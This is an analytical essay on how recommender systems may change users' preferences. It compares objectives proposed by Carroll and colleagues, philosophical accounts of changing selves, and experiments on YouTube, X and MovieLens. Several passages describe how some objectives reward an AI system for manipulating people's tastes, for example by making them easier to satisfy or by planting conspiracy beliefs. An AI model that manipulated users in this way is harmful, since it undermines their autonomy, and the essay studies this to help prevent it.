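History films are best by Ana's starting taste, outrage clips by her shifted taste, and language lessons by her grown taste. More data wouldn't resolve this conflict, because we already know every rule that governs her. Carroll and colleagues also assume full knowledge of a person's possible preferences and how they change, and the conflict remains.

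### The same numbers with a different story

Bob's case is ambiguous too. By his original preferences, leaving him alone is worth 10 and exposing him to conspiracy theories is worth −100. If he comes to believe the theories, then by his new preferences exposure is worth 100 and leaving him alone is worth −100. Most readers will side with his original preferences, since the new ones seem to come from illegitimate influence.

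Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone, which she values at 10, or nudge her to exercise, which she values at −100. A nudge would energise her, and she would then value nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she was tired and wouldn't want a nudge. This time, many readers will be inclined to side with Diana as she would be after the nudge.

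If both reactions are right, no formula that uses only the numbers can be right about both cases, because a system that follows it must either influence both people or leave both alone. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an environment in which the system starts at random with Bob or Diana and will treat one of them wrongly, whatever general objective the designer chooses.

The numbers leave out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are usually false and that exercise is usually good for people. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on this omission. But they think it would be very hard in practice to elicit everything relevant from people and express it as rewards, so a system could easily learn similar numbers for cases that call for opposite treatment.

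A reader can also reject one of the reactions. Diana doesn't want the nudge, and giving it anyway may be paternalistic. Someone who gives her wishes the same weight as Bob's will want the same policy in both cases and can accept the formula. Carroll and colleagues themselves rate leaving Diana alone as more or less acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. But their argument doesn't depend on her case, since any pair of cases that have equal numbers but deserve different treatment would be enough.

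Some of the missing information may be about the change in preferences itself. In this framework, people can express a view about being influenced only through the values they give to actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest also letting people express meta-preferences, which could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's.

### Eight objectives

In the table, P₀ is a probability under the baseline policy π₀, and P_π is a probability under the recommender's policy. In every row except the last, the system maximises the expected value of the formula.

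| Objective | Formula | Motive | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σₜ r(xₜ, uₜ) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards the system for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Σₜ r(xₜ, u_end) | People judge better in hindsight | Gives earlier objections no weight |
| Initial | Σₜ r(xₜ, u₁) | Changing preferences should not raise the score | Can lock people into old preferences |
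| Natural | Σₜ Σᵤ P₀(uₜ = u) · r(xₜ, u) | People change without the system too | Gives no credit for better preferences than the baseline would produce |
| Constrained real-time | Σₜ r(xₜ, uₜ), provided that P_π(u₁, …, u_H) = P₀(u₁, …, u_H) | Without influence, current preferences are a sensible guide | May permit little except the baseline |
| Myopic | r(xₜ, uₜ), separately at each step | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Can still change people, and may not be truly myopic |
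| Privileged | Σₜ r(xₜ, u*) | One set of preferences, u*, is the right one | Someone has to choose u* |
| Unambiguous desirability | E_π[ Σₜ r(xₜ, u) ] ≥ E_π₀[ Σₜ r(xₜ, u) ] for every u | The system should be no worse than its absence by any of the person's preferences | May permit only the baseline |

### Choosing the right preferences in advance

The privileged objective scores everything by one set of preferences, whether or not the person currently has them. It would give the expected answers for Bob and Diana if the designer chose the preferences of the original Bob and the energised Diana, but those answers would come from the designer's choice rather than from the objective. For Ana, it can recommend history films, clips or lessons throughout, depending on which taste the designer favours.

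A single definition may be acceptable in a service with a narrow purpose, such as a language course. A general platform influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could hand-design one objective that works acceptably in all these areas.

Some writers have proposed ideal preferences as a general answer. In "ideal observer" theories, the right evaluation is the one a calm, impartial and fully informed person would make. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed looking for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach such a state, so a platform can't ask anyone in it what they prefer. The platform would have to infer the answer from what ordinary people say and do, which requires a theory of the mistakes they make.

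Choosing the right preferences to serve doesn't prevent unwelcome influence either. Parfit's would-be poet might be right to value poetry above happiness, but a system that served this ambition would still turn him into someone who hated being a poet.

### Keeping preferences on their natural course

The constrained objective rules out every policy that would change how a person's preferences develop, then ranks the rest by current preferences. Without a recommender, Ana's tastes are Starting in the first two sessions and Grown in the third. Showing a clip in either of the first two sessions would change this, so the system can't show one then. The highest-scoring sequence left is A, A, C, with 17.

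Serving Ana's natural preferences also gave A, A, C, but this objective and the constrained one differ when the best content changes her taste. In the variant where clips were worth 6 under her starting taste, the natural objective gave B, B, C, which shifted her taste, while the constrained objective would still give A, A, C.

The formula covers the tastes Ana brings to the three sessions but not the one she leaves with. If clips were worth 8 to her grown taste, the system would show her a clip last and leave her with a taste for outrage. A designer could fix this by including the taste she has afterwards.

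The larger problem is that almost anything a recommender shows a real person could make a slight difference to the probability of some later preference, and the constraint allows none. Carroll and colleagues list optimal policies for five of their examples, and the constrained policy is the baseline in all five. Caps on preference change, like those of Kanwal and Tran, would relax the requirement.

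### Requiring every preference to agree

Unambiguous desirability allows a policy to influence a person's preferences as long as it does at least as well as the baseline by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Several policies may meet this condition, so Carroll and colleagues choose one that no other qualifying policy could improve on by some preferences without doing worse by others.

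In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to pursue either career, or do nothing and leave Taylor stuck. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor pursued, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But the present Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all consider being stuck the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows the system to encourage either career, but gives it no reason to favour one.

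The rule is attractive partly because it never compares the strength of one set of preferences with that of another. It requires only that the policy match or beat the baseline under each set. In the earlier example, where the value of being left alone rose from 5 to 25, the rule would have rejected the influence because the person was better off left alone under both sets of preferences.

For Ana, though, the rule permits only A, A, A. History films are the best choice in every session by her starting taste, so any other sequence scores below the baseline. A, A, C scores 11 against 15. It also scores 5 against 6 by her shifted taste, which she would acquire only if the platform showed her clips. The rule can therefore reject a recommendation because of preferences that only the recommender could produce, even if the recommender never produces them.

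A platform would also need to know all those preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning them from a large and varied group of people, assuming that different people can share a cognitive state and would change in the same way. A platform that missed some preferences could approve policies that the rule would reject if it were applied to all of them.

Even a policy that passes may leave someone less satisfied. In the example of the man who drinks too little water, Carroll and colleagues list making him more anxious about dehydration as an optimal policy under this rule. Drinking two units is at least as good as drinking one under every set of preferences he could have. But he would rate two units at −5 once he was anxious, whereas he rated one unit at −1 before. The rule compares outcomes within each set of preferences and doesn't count the satisfaction he loses by moving from one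 set to another.

### Whether caution is a defect

Carroll and colleagues worry that both cautious objectives may be too conservative. But they also think this conservatism can be useful, because if no policy is unambiguously better than doing nothing, the designer may have reason to ask whether to build the system at all.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) argues for a milder form of caution. When a recommendation's benefit is uncertain or likely negative, the recommender should either abstain and let the traveller choose, or prefer options that are less likely to leave her worse off. Better evidence could remove the need for this caution, but it wouldn't help in Ana's case, where we already know the facts and her tastes lead to conflicting judgments of them.

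Unambiguous desirability looks too cautious in her case. A, A, C gives her at least as much as the baseline in every session, judged by her taste at the time, and doesn't alter how her tastes change. It fails the test only because it does worse by a taste she has outgrown and a taste she never acquires. The rule also ignores the size of gains and losses. A loss of 0.01 by one taste would block a gain of 100 by another, because weighing them would require comparing amounts across tastes, which the rule avoids.

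But Alice's request that her assistant refuse to order unhealthy food is also a preference she later drops, and the same rule protects it. To honour Alice's old preference and disregard Ana's, a designer needs a reason that isn't in the scores, such as the fact that Alice explicitly asked the assistant to hold her to her earlier decision and Ana did not.

Ashton and Franklin think it is a mistake to stop recommenders from changing preferences, because users often consent to the change. Inaction also has drawbacks, as the examples of Taylor and Diana show, and it preserves whatever the baseline contains. Suppose Ana's baseline is the competitor that shows her only clips. Then B, B, B is the only sequence that passes the test of unambiguous desirability, because no other sequence scores 24 by her shifted taste. The constrained objective also leads to B, B, B, because its constraint requires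 reproducing the tastes the competitor would have given her.

### Preference, choice and welfare

The comparison so far assumes that satisfying the right preferences benefits the person who has them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that recommender research has no coherent basis for this assumption. In the usual account, a recommender estimates users' preferences and uses them to find good items. It is justified by its benefit to users, measured by how well it satisfies their preferences. They call this justification severely undertheorised and defective, because researchers lack a coherent view of how preference, choice and welfare are related. They say the field instead appeals loosely to economic theories that later work in behavioural science and philosophy has contradicted.

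When Ana picks a clip, the platform infers that she values it highly, and then assumes that getting it makes her better off. Both steps in this usual account need support. She may have clicked out of habit, and even if she sincerely wants the clip, it may do her no good. The paper on travel gives an example of the first problem. Two people who visit the same places may weigh the cost of the journey against the enjoyment very differently, so a system that treats them as alike because they behave alike can misjudge what benefits each of them.

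Ashton and Franklin call the term "preferences" "unconscionably vague" because researchers also use it for beliefs, moods and psychological traits. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as the output of the best available method for learning how she would now evaluate each step. They acknowledge that such methods also pick up errors and passing urges. For example, a method that assumes people play chess well may infer that a bad player is trying to lose. They add that the right objective depends on what welfare is for a person who changes, which philosophers still dispute.

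A defender of recommenders could drop the claim about welfare and say instead that the system respects people's choices, as a librarian fetches the book a reader asks for without judging whether it will do her good. This reply avoids much of Khosrowi and Beck's criticism, but it makes influence a more serious problem, because a librarian who had worked to change what the reader asked for could hardly claim to respect her choice.

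### Whether there are true preferences to find

Another response is that a person's changing choices hide a stable true preference, which better methods will recover by removing the errors in those choices. This works for some errors. If someone clicks a headline because it misled her, we can ask what she would have clicked had it been accurate.

In other cases, removing the distortion may leave no preference at all. Suppose a viewer always picks the first film in a list, whether it is a history film or a comedy. He may have had no preference between the two before he saw the list, and he has to see them in some order. We can still treat the order's effect as an error and try to work out which film he would choose without it. But if he had no earlier preference, a method that assumes he did will produce an answer based only on its assumptions.

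Carroll and colleagues doubt both that people have a single true reward function and that anyone could recover it. They still use the term because designers need something to work with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll, Ashton and Franklin wrote with Zhi-Xuan, examines the wider assumptions behind this practice under the name "preferentist" alignment. One assumption is that human behaviour comes close to maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility function can represent. The viewer who picks from the top of the list doesn't fit that description well.

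### One person as several selves

Philosophers studied the conflict between earlier and later preferences before recommenders existed. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes a most prudent life as one in which a person always acts to best coordinate and satisfy their past, present and future desires. Coordinating these desires is difficult when they conflict.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, rejects several ways of avoiding the conflict between a person's values at different times, such as denying that the values really change or picking out one true set. He proposes taking a weighted average of the values of the person's past, present and future selves. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he explains that he wrote the book after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour remaining child-free, while the values he would have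 as a parent might favour adopting. He argues that in making such a choice, he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values.

A simple version for Ana gives each of her three tastes a fixed weight. With equal weights, a history film averages 4, a clip 4.7 and a lesson 3, so B, B, B wins. If the starting and grown tastes have equal weight, clips win whenever the shifted taste has more than a quarter of the total weight. If the shifted taste has no weight, lessons win once the grown taste has more than two thirds. Someone therefore has to decide how much each taste should count before the average can settle the dispute.

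We might count only the tastes Ana actually has, weighting each by the number of sessions in which she has it. The sequence B, B, B then scores 19, compared with 15 for A, A, A and 13 for A, A, C. But a recommender could then get the highest score by creating a taste that its own recommendations satisfy. To prevent this, the weights would have to depend on how Ana came to have each taste, which brings back the question of which influences are legitimate.

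*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that when designers combine different people's preferences, methods from voting theory can't excuse them from making consequential value judgements, because someone has to choose, for example, what people vote on. Similarly, if a person whose preferences change is treated as several selves, the designer has to choose which selves get a vote.

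Government "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, raise the same difficulty. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses Paul and Sunstein's objection that if a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because of that change. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew adds that philosophers have discussed at length what changing preferences mean for rational choice, but hardly what they mean for autonomy. That omission matters for recommenders because someone deciding whether to adopt a child is choosing her own future values, whereas a recommender would select them for her.

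### Help without a single optimum

Carroll and colleagues suggest that there may be no definitive notion of the best policy for people whose preferences change, and cite Parfit's work in support. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another without a theory that settles such cases. A good teacher changes what her students care about, and most of us can tell her from a cult recruiter, even if we can't write down the rule we use. An AI system might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without an objective that is right in every case.

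The reply is persuasive within limits. Taylor needs a push towards one of two careers, and it hardly matters that neither is best by every preference. Many recommendations probably also involve several good options and little disagreement about the bad ones.

Unlike a teacher, though, a recommender can respond to a complaint only if its designers have given users a way to object. Carroll and colleagues also compare the problem to combining the preferences of different people, where collective decisions are still made despite impossibility results. But voters can see the rules of an election and campaign to change them, while few users know what their recommender maximises.

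## Whether recommenders change what people want in practice

The more recommenders change people's preferences, the more the choice between these definitions matters. Suppose outrage clips never changed Ana's taste. The real-time objective and the natural-preference objective with no service as the baseline would then both select A, A, C. The platform would mainly need to estimate her tastes correctly, which it would do mostly by correcting for biased data. If recommendations change tastes a lot, how we judge a recommender depends on the baseline, as it did when a competitor's clips counted towards Ana's natural preferences.

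Researchers rarely measure preferences directly. They measure what people see, choose or believe about an item, or what attitudes they report. A recommender can change any of these without changing what people want, for example by finally showing them something they already liked.

### What models of drifting preferences assume

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, model a user whose taste always runs slightly ahead of the system's estimate of it. The system gives each item a score s, using the multiply-and-add rule from matrix factorisation, and shows high-scoring items more often. It predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Her true probability of liking it is

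σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²).

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily the user is influenced. The factor α, which equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, keeps the result between 0 and 1.

For a user with γ = 0.5, the system predicts a 62 percent chance that she will like an item with a score of 0.5, but the true chance is 79 percent. For an item with a score of −0.5, the predicted chance is 38 percent and the true chance is 21 percent. At a score of 2, the two chances are within a percentage point of each other, because in the model people with firm opinions hardly change them.

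The system learns from her responses and moves its estimate towards her true taste. But the model defines her taste relative to the estimate, so her taste then moves beyond the new estimate too. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary in every dimension the system uses, each expected update moves the list of numbers that represents the user further from zero. Her likes and dislikes, as the system represents them, never settle. This holds even if the content she drifts towards is rare in the catalogue.

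The outward push comes entirely from r, which the researchers chose. If γ were 0, she would respond exactly as predicted and the expected update would be zero. The theorem shows what follows if people drift in this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

Kalimeris and colleagues' drift rule conflicts with Lankireddy and colleagues' model on items a person mildly dislikes. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, showing her such an item makes her like it more, but under the drift rule she likes it even less than the system predicted. A platform that wanted to broaden people's tastes with a more varied feed could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two models.

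Simulation results also conflict. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), each simulated online shopper bought a wider range of products as the recommender kept retraining. The group's 2026 simulations produced the opposite result.

In a large experiment by Kalimeris and colleagues on a video recommender at Facebook, reducing people's exposure to potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2 percent. The experiment doesn't test whether people's preferences drifted. They may have engaged more because their tastes had stopped narrowing, or because they had never much liked the content.

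### Ratings, beliefs and choices

Laboratory experiments can change what a recommender tells people while keeping the item the same. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three such experiments on anchoring, the tendency for people's judgements to move towards a number they have just seen. Here, that number was the system's predicted rating. The first two experiments used television programmes and surveyed viewers immediately. The effect was continuous and linear, so doubling the change in the displayed prediction roughly doubled the change in people's own ratings.

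Of the experiments discussed here, these come closest to measuring preferences, because people rated the item itself when they consumed it. But an anchored rating could mean that someone enjoyed the programme more, or only that she picked a higher number for the same enjoyment. An immediate survey also can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day. Even if only the number changes, a system that learns from ratings is then learning partly from its own earlier predictions.

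Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran a longer experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. It covered 1,006 users over about six months in 2021. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three groups of 250, matched on predicted rating:

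- The site could recommend films in the first group, and also asked the user what she expected to think of some of them.
- It asked about films in the second group but never recommended them, so she saw only a title and poster.
- It did neither with films in the third group.

The second group lets the researchers separate the effect of being reminded that a film exists from the effect of a recommendation. In their preferred comparison, users watched 1.2 percent of the films in the third group. Asking about a film raised this by 0.2 percentage points (standard error 0.1), and recommending it added another 1.8 points (standard error 0.2). A looser measure, which counted every rating a user entered as a film watched, put the two effects at 1.1 and 1.3 points. Recommendations clearly affected choices on either measure, but the estimated effect of a reminder depended heavily on how the researchers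 counted films as watched.

The effects on beliefs were much smaller. Users said how good they expected a film to be and how sure they were. On average, a recommendation didn't detectably change their certainty or bring their expected rating closer to the system's prediction. But for the users who had been least sure, it narrowed the gap between their expected rating and the prediction by roughly 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The comparison may understate the effect because it excludes anyone the recommendation persuaded to watch the film.

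Recommendations also made users look up more information. They visited a film's details page 1.2 percent of the time without a recommendation and 5.7 percent with one. In a later version of the work, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2024), Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues conclude that information matters more than exposure, especially for less experienced users.

Recommendations can change what people choose without changing their tastes. In Aridor and colleagues' model, how much a person would enjoy each film is fixed, but she is uncertain about it. Watching one film teaches her about similar ones, so a recommendation today can change what she picks next month. The researchers found evidence that people learned about similar films from those they had watched, but no evidence that they did so from recommendations alone.

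The design also couldn't have detected most changes in taste, because it compares three groups of films within the same person. If six months of recommendations had made someone like horror more, she would have become keener on the horror films in all three groups, and the differences between the groups would have stayed roughly the same. The experiment ended with the recommendations still running, so it doesn't show what users would have chosen once they stopped.

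### What YouTube recommends to partisan viewers

Public concern has focused less on films than on politics, and especially on whether YouTube leads viewers to extreme content. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this with automated accounts that replay real people's viewing. They chose 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users. Of these, 93 came from heavy consumers of far-right videos, who accounted for only about 1 percent of all the histories they sampled. Each test worked as follows:

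1. Four bots watch the same 60 videos that a real user watched, so YouTube has the same record of each.
2. One bot continues with the next 60 videos from the real user's history.
3. The other three follow recommendations for 60 videos. One takes the top item in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the homepage.
4. The researchers compare how partisan the videos were, using a score for each channel.

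The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users did. The difference was small for centrist users and grew with the user's partisanship. If the first 60 videos included 30 more from the far right, the gap widened by roughly one standard deviation of the partisanship score.

In a second experiment, bots switched from watching a far-right user's history to watching a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar 30 to 40 videos after the switch, whether the bot had first watched 30 partisan videos or 120. On the homepage, a few far-right videos remained 90 videos after the switch, and recommendations changed more slowly for bots with a longer partisan history.

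These results are good evidence against the idea that YouTube, by default, pushed people with partisan histories further in early 2023. They don't cover the system before its 2019 changes, or viewing on phones. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how YouTube responded.

We can learn much less from the experiment about whether YouTube changes people, because bots have no tastes to change. The "forgetting" in the second experiment is a property of YouTube's records. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a user's preference as the gap between what she watched and what the bots watched, and they conclude that consumption mostly reflects preferences. But the real users had been receiving YouTube's recommendations all along. Suppose a platform showed Ana a clip in the first session, and she then sought out clips in the next two. A bot that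 had the same first session and then took a mixture of recommendations would see fewer clips. The method would count the difference as Ana's preference, even though the first clip had produced that preference.

The same result could arise even in the model that Kalimeris and colleagues describe, where recommendations drive the drift in a user's taste. Her taste in that model is always more pronounced than the system's estimate of it, so she could seek out more extreme items than the system recommends.

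### Political attitudes on X

Experiments that survey people can detect changes in their stated views, which experiments with bots can't. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users in the United States to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, assigned at random. The trial ran without the company's involvement for an average of seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it.

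About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals for switching on. None of the effects of switching off was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
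|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

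On one question, 41 percent of users who switched to the algorithmic feed expressed a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky, compared with 33 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalties didn't change. The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

The content of the feeds is a plausible cause. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. The algorithmic feed had about 20 percent more conservative posts, about 3 percent more liberal posts and 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations.

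These outcomes are political attitudes. Someone who now ranks immigration above healthcare wants something different from government, but not necessarily from her feed. Part of the change could also come from new beliefs about the facts. Whom people follow is closer to a preference about content. Among participants who switched to the algorithm, 11.7 percent followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who didn't switch. Exposure could explain part of this difference, since people can't follow an account they have never come across. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the algorithm increased posts from liberal and conservative activists by about the same amount, yet participants followed more of the conservative activists and not more of the liberal ones.

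### Whether the change outlasts the algorithm

If the algorithm's effect had been fully reversible and the same for everyone, switching it off should have changed the overall measure of attitudes by about −0.12. The estimated change was 0.02, with a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. Participants who switched the algorithm on followed new accounts, which would have stayed in their feeds if they had switched back to the chronological setting. To check this, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds of people who had spent the trial on the algorithmic one. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these feeds than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting, though the confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5.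 Users who had been on the algorithm before the trial kept following the same kinds of accounts when they switched it off.

The trial didn't switch anyone to the algorithmic feed and then back again, so the evidence that the effect lasts is indirect. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but these people may also have differed in ways that no survey recorded, such as how much they like to control what they see.

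The explanation also leaves open whether the person herself changed in any lasting way. The accounts she followed because of the algorithm stay on her follow list and continue to influence what she sees. If someone removed them from the list, her opinions might drift back. The recommender's own data may have played the same role in Luo and colleagues' experiment with celebrity clips.

Whether the influence persists in her tastes or in her settings may not matter much to someone using X, but it matters a great deal for the definitions. If it persists in her settings, a platform could reset them to restore her natural preferences, but if it persists in her tastes, a reset would leave her with a feed she no longer likes.

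### Two readings of small effects

Many studies have found no effect on attitudes. According to Gauthier and colleagues, a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The switch changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

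Hosseinmardi and colleagues favour the reading that recommenders have little influence on people. They cite research that followed real viewers for many months. On average, these viewers did not watch more radical content over time or as a session went on, and what they watched on YouTube closely matched what they read elsewhere. When the social network Parler shut down, its users mostly found similar conspiratorial content on other sites. People with settled interests seem to find what they want with or without a particular recommender.

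The other reading is that the studies are too short and compare the wrong things. Barlacchi and colleagues note that experiments on real platforms are limited by what companies permit and by short observation periods. The Facebook and Instagram study also compared two groups who had built their follow lists while using the algorithm, perhaps for years, so both had already received most of whatever influence it had. Studies of long-standing users have the same weakness, since a taste formed in someone's first month on YouTube would look stable in later measurements.

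A seven-week trial may not reveal whether small weekly shifts add up to a large change. Suppose a recommender moves people by 0.01 standard deviations a week. If the shifts add up without fading, the total is 0.07 after seven weeks and about 1.6 after three years. If people lose 5 percent of the accumulated shift each week, the total is 0.06 after seven weeks and levels off at 0.2. The trial on X couldn't have distinguished the first recommender, which would transform its users, from the second, which would barely affect them, because its estimates of the effect of switching on had a margin of error of nearly 0.09 in either direction.

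Experiments that pay people to leave a platform use a cleaner baseline. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In another experiment, during the 2020 election, leaving Facebook reduced support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance. Leaving Facebook also removes friends' posts, groups and messages, so these experiments measure the effect of the platform rather than of its recommender.

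The results from X are good evidence that feed algorithms influence political opinions, since an effect of 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks is not negligible. They don't show that the influence keeps growing, and the absence of any effect on partisanship counts against the more dramatic claims. The evidence is weaker still for tastes in films, music or videos, which are the subject of much of the argument about preferences. The MovieLens experiment and the YouTube audit answered the questions they were designed for well, but neither could have detected a change like Ana's.

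### A trial that could tell them apart

Researchers still need to measure how people's valuations of the same items differ after different lengths of time with a recommender, and whether those differences last after people stop using it. A platform could randomly assign new users to its recommender for one month, three months or a year, and give them a non-personalised feed for the rest of the year. At the end of the year, it would show everyone the same randomly chosen sets of items, record what they chose and ask how much they valued it. It would then clear everyone's follow list, switch them all to the non-personalised feed, and repeat the test some months later.

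If influence is weak, the groups should give similar answers on the first test. If it builds up with exposure, the groups that spent longer with the recommender should differ more from a group that never used it. The second test would show whether the differences had faded once neither the recommender nor the follow list could sustain them. The group with a month's exposure would have had longer to revert by the first test, so the platform would also need to test each group on the day its exposure ended.

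The platform would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between them. That is a small number for a large platform, but most academics would find it hard to recruit so many people, particularly if many drop out over a year.

Finding people whom recommenders haven't already influenced would be harder. The platform could avoid this problem by randomising topics instead of people. It would pick several topics that a user had never watched videos about, such as beekeeping or chess, promote a random half of them for a year and keep the rest out of her recommendations. It would then show her random videos from both groups, all new to her. Unlike the MovieLens design, this could detect a new taste for a whole kind of content, because the platform would have recommended nothing on the comparison topics during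 the year.

She might still prefer the promoted subjects only because she had found out she liked them. To check this, the platform could let her sample several videos from the withheld subjects before the final test. If the gap then closed, the recommender had probably introduced her to subjects she was already inclined to enjoy. If the gap remained, that would suggest a year of recommendations had changed what she wanted.

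## What interaction logs can and cannot reveal about preferences

Few platforms will run a year-long trial to find out whether their recommender changes people, but all of them keep interaction logs. Even a log of billions of choices may not contain the answer, because two different accounts of the same users can imply exactly the same log. If the accounts differ on what someone would have wanted, that quantity is not identified, and more data of the same kind won't help.

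### From predicting clicks to reconstructing another past

A platform can most easily use interaction logs to predict how users will behave if the recommender stays the same. It can fit a model to last month's sessions and test it on this month's. It doesn't have to separate taste from habit, or a user's own interests from those the recommender gave her, because all of these will keep affecting her clicks as before.

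Predicting behaviour under a new policy is harder. Krauth and colleagues show that when tastes are fixed, a platform can do this by adjusting for the predictions its old system used to choose items. If tastes respond to recommendations, the platform must also account for what each user saw earlier, and the log must include people who saw the sequences of items the new policy would produce. The platform can then simulate the new policy session by session, but it still won't know whether anyone's preferences changed.

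It is much harder to work out what a particular person would want now if the policy had been different in the past. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues estimate this by using everything the user did later to infer her state at the start, then running that state forward under the other policy. If we knew how preferences change, both stages would be routine probability calculations. Without that knowledge, we can't tell how much her later choices reveal about her starting point. If recommendations hardly affect Ana, her choices in the third session are good evidence of what she was like in the first, but if they affect her strongly, those choices mostly reflect what the platform showed her.

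### Two populations with the same log

Suppose a platform shows every user an outrage clip in session 1. In session 2, it shows another clip only to those who clicked on the first.

In one population with fixed tastes, half the users click on any clip with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The click rate in session 1 is 0.50. Four fifths of the people who click in that session come from the first half, so the click rate among them in session 2 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

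In the other population, everyone starts with a click probability of 0.50, and clicking on a clip raises it to 0.68. The click rates are again 0.50 and 0.68.

The two logs are identical. In each, 34 percent of users click twice, 16 percent click once and then ignore the second clip, and 50 percent ignore the first clip and never see another. Without session 1, the people who clicked in it would have a click rate of 0.68 in session 2 if tastes are fixed, and 0.50 if clicking changes tastes. By the standard of counterfactual preferences, the platform has changed nobody in the first population and half of its users in the second.

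### What a random holdout adds

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users from which the platform withholds something. Suppose the platform shows no clip to a holdout in session 1, then shows a clip to everyone in session 2.

If tastes are fixed, both groups have a click rate of 0.50 in session 2. In the exposed group, the rate is 0.68 for people who clicked the first clip and 0.32 for those who didn't, which averages to 0.50. If clicking raises interest, the rate is still 0.68 for the clickers, but the non-clickers stay at 0.50, so the exposed group averages 0.59, compared with 0.50 in the holdout. The difference of 0.09 is the average effect of showing people the first clip.

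The result of this test depends on how the first clip affects people who don't click it. Suppose that ignoring the clip lowers their click probability from 0.50 to 0.32. The exposed group then averages 0.50, the same as the holdout, even though the first clip has changed everyone who saw it.

| Click rate | Fixed tastes | Clicking raises interest | Clicking raises interest and ignoring lowers it |
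|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Session 2, clicked before | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Session 2, ignored the first clip | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Session 2, whole exposed group | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Session 2, holdout | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Session 2, the same clickers if they had not seen the first clip | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The "fixed tastes" column differs from the last column only in the bottom row, which no platform can observe. A longer experiment might not distinguish the two populations. With fixed tastes, people who have clicked on two clips out of two will click on a third with probability 0.76, because nearly all of them are keen users. Influence could also raise the click probability of everyone who has clicked twice to 0.76. If influence produced the same probability as fixed tastes after every possible history, the two populations would behave identically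 under every policy for showing and withholding clips.

Real influence is unlikely to match fixed tastes so exactly, and other evidence can help tell them apart. If answers to a sign-up survey predict who will click on the first clip, not everyone started with a 0.50 chance of clicking. The platform could also play the clip automatically for a random group, so that watching it no longer depends on choosing it. In the next session, that group would click at a rate of 0.50 if tastes are fixed and 0.68 if watching creates the interest. But a clip that people have to sit through may not affect them the same way as one they chose.

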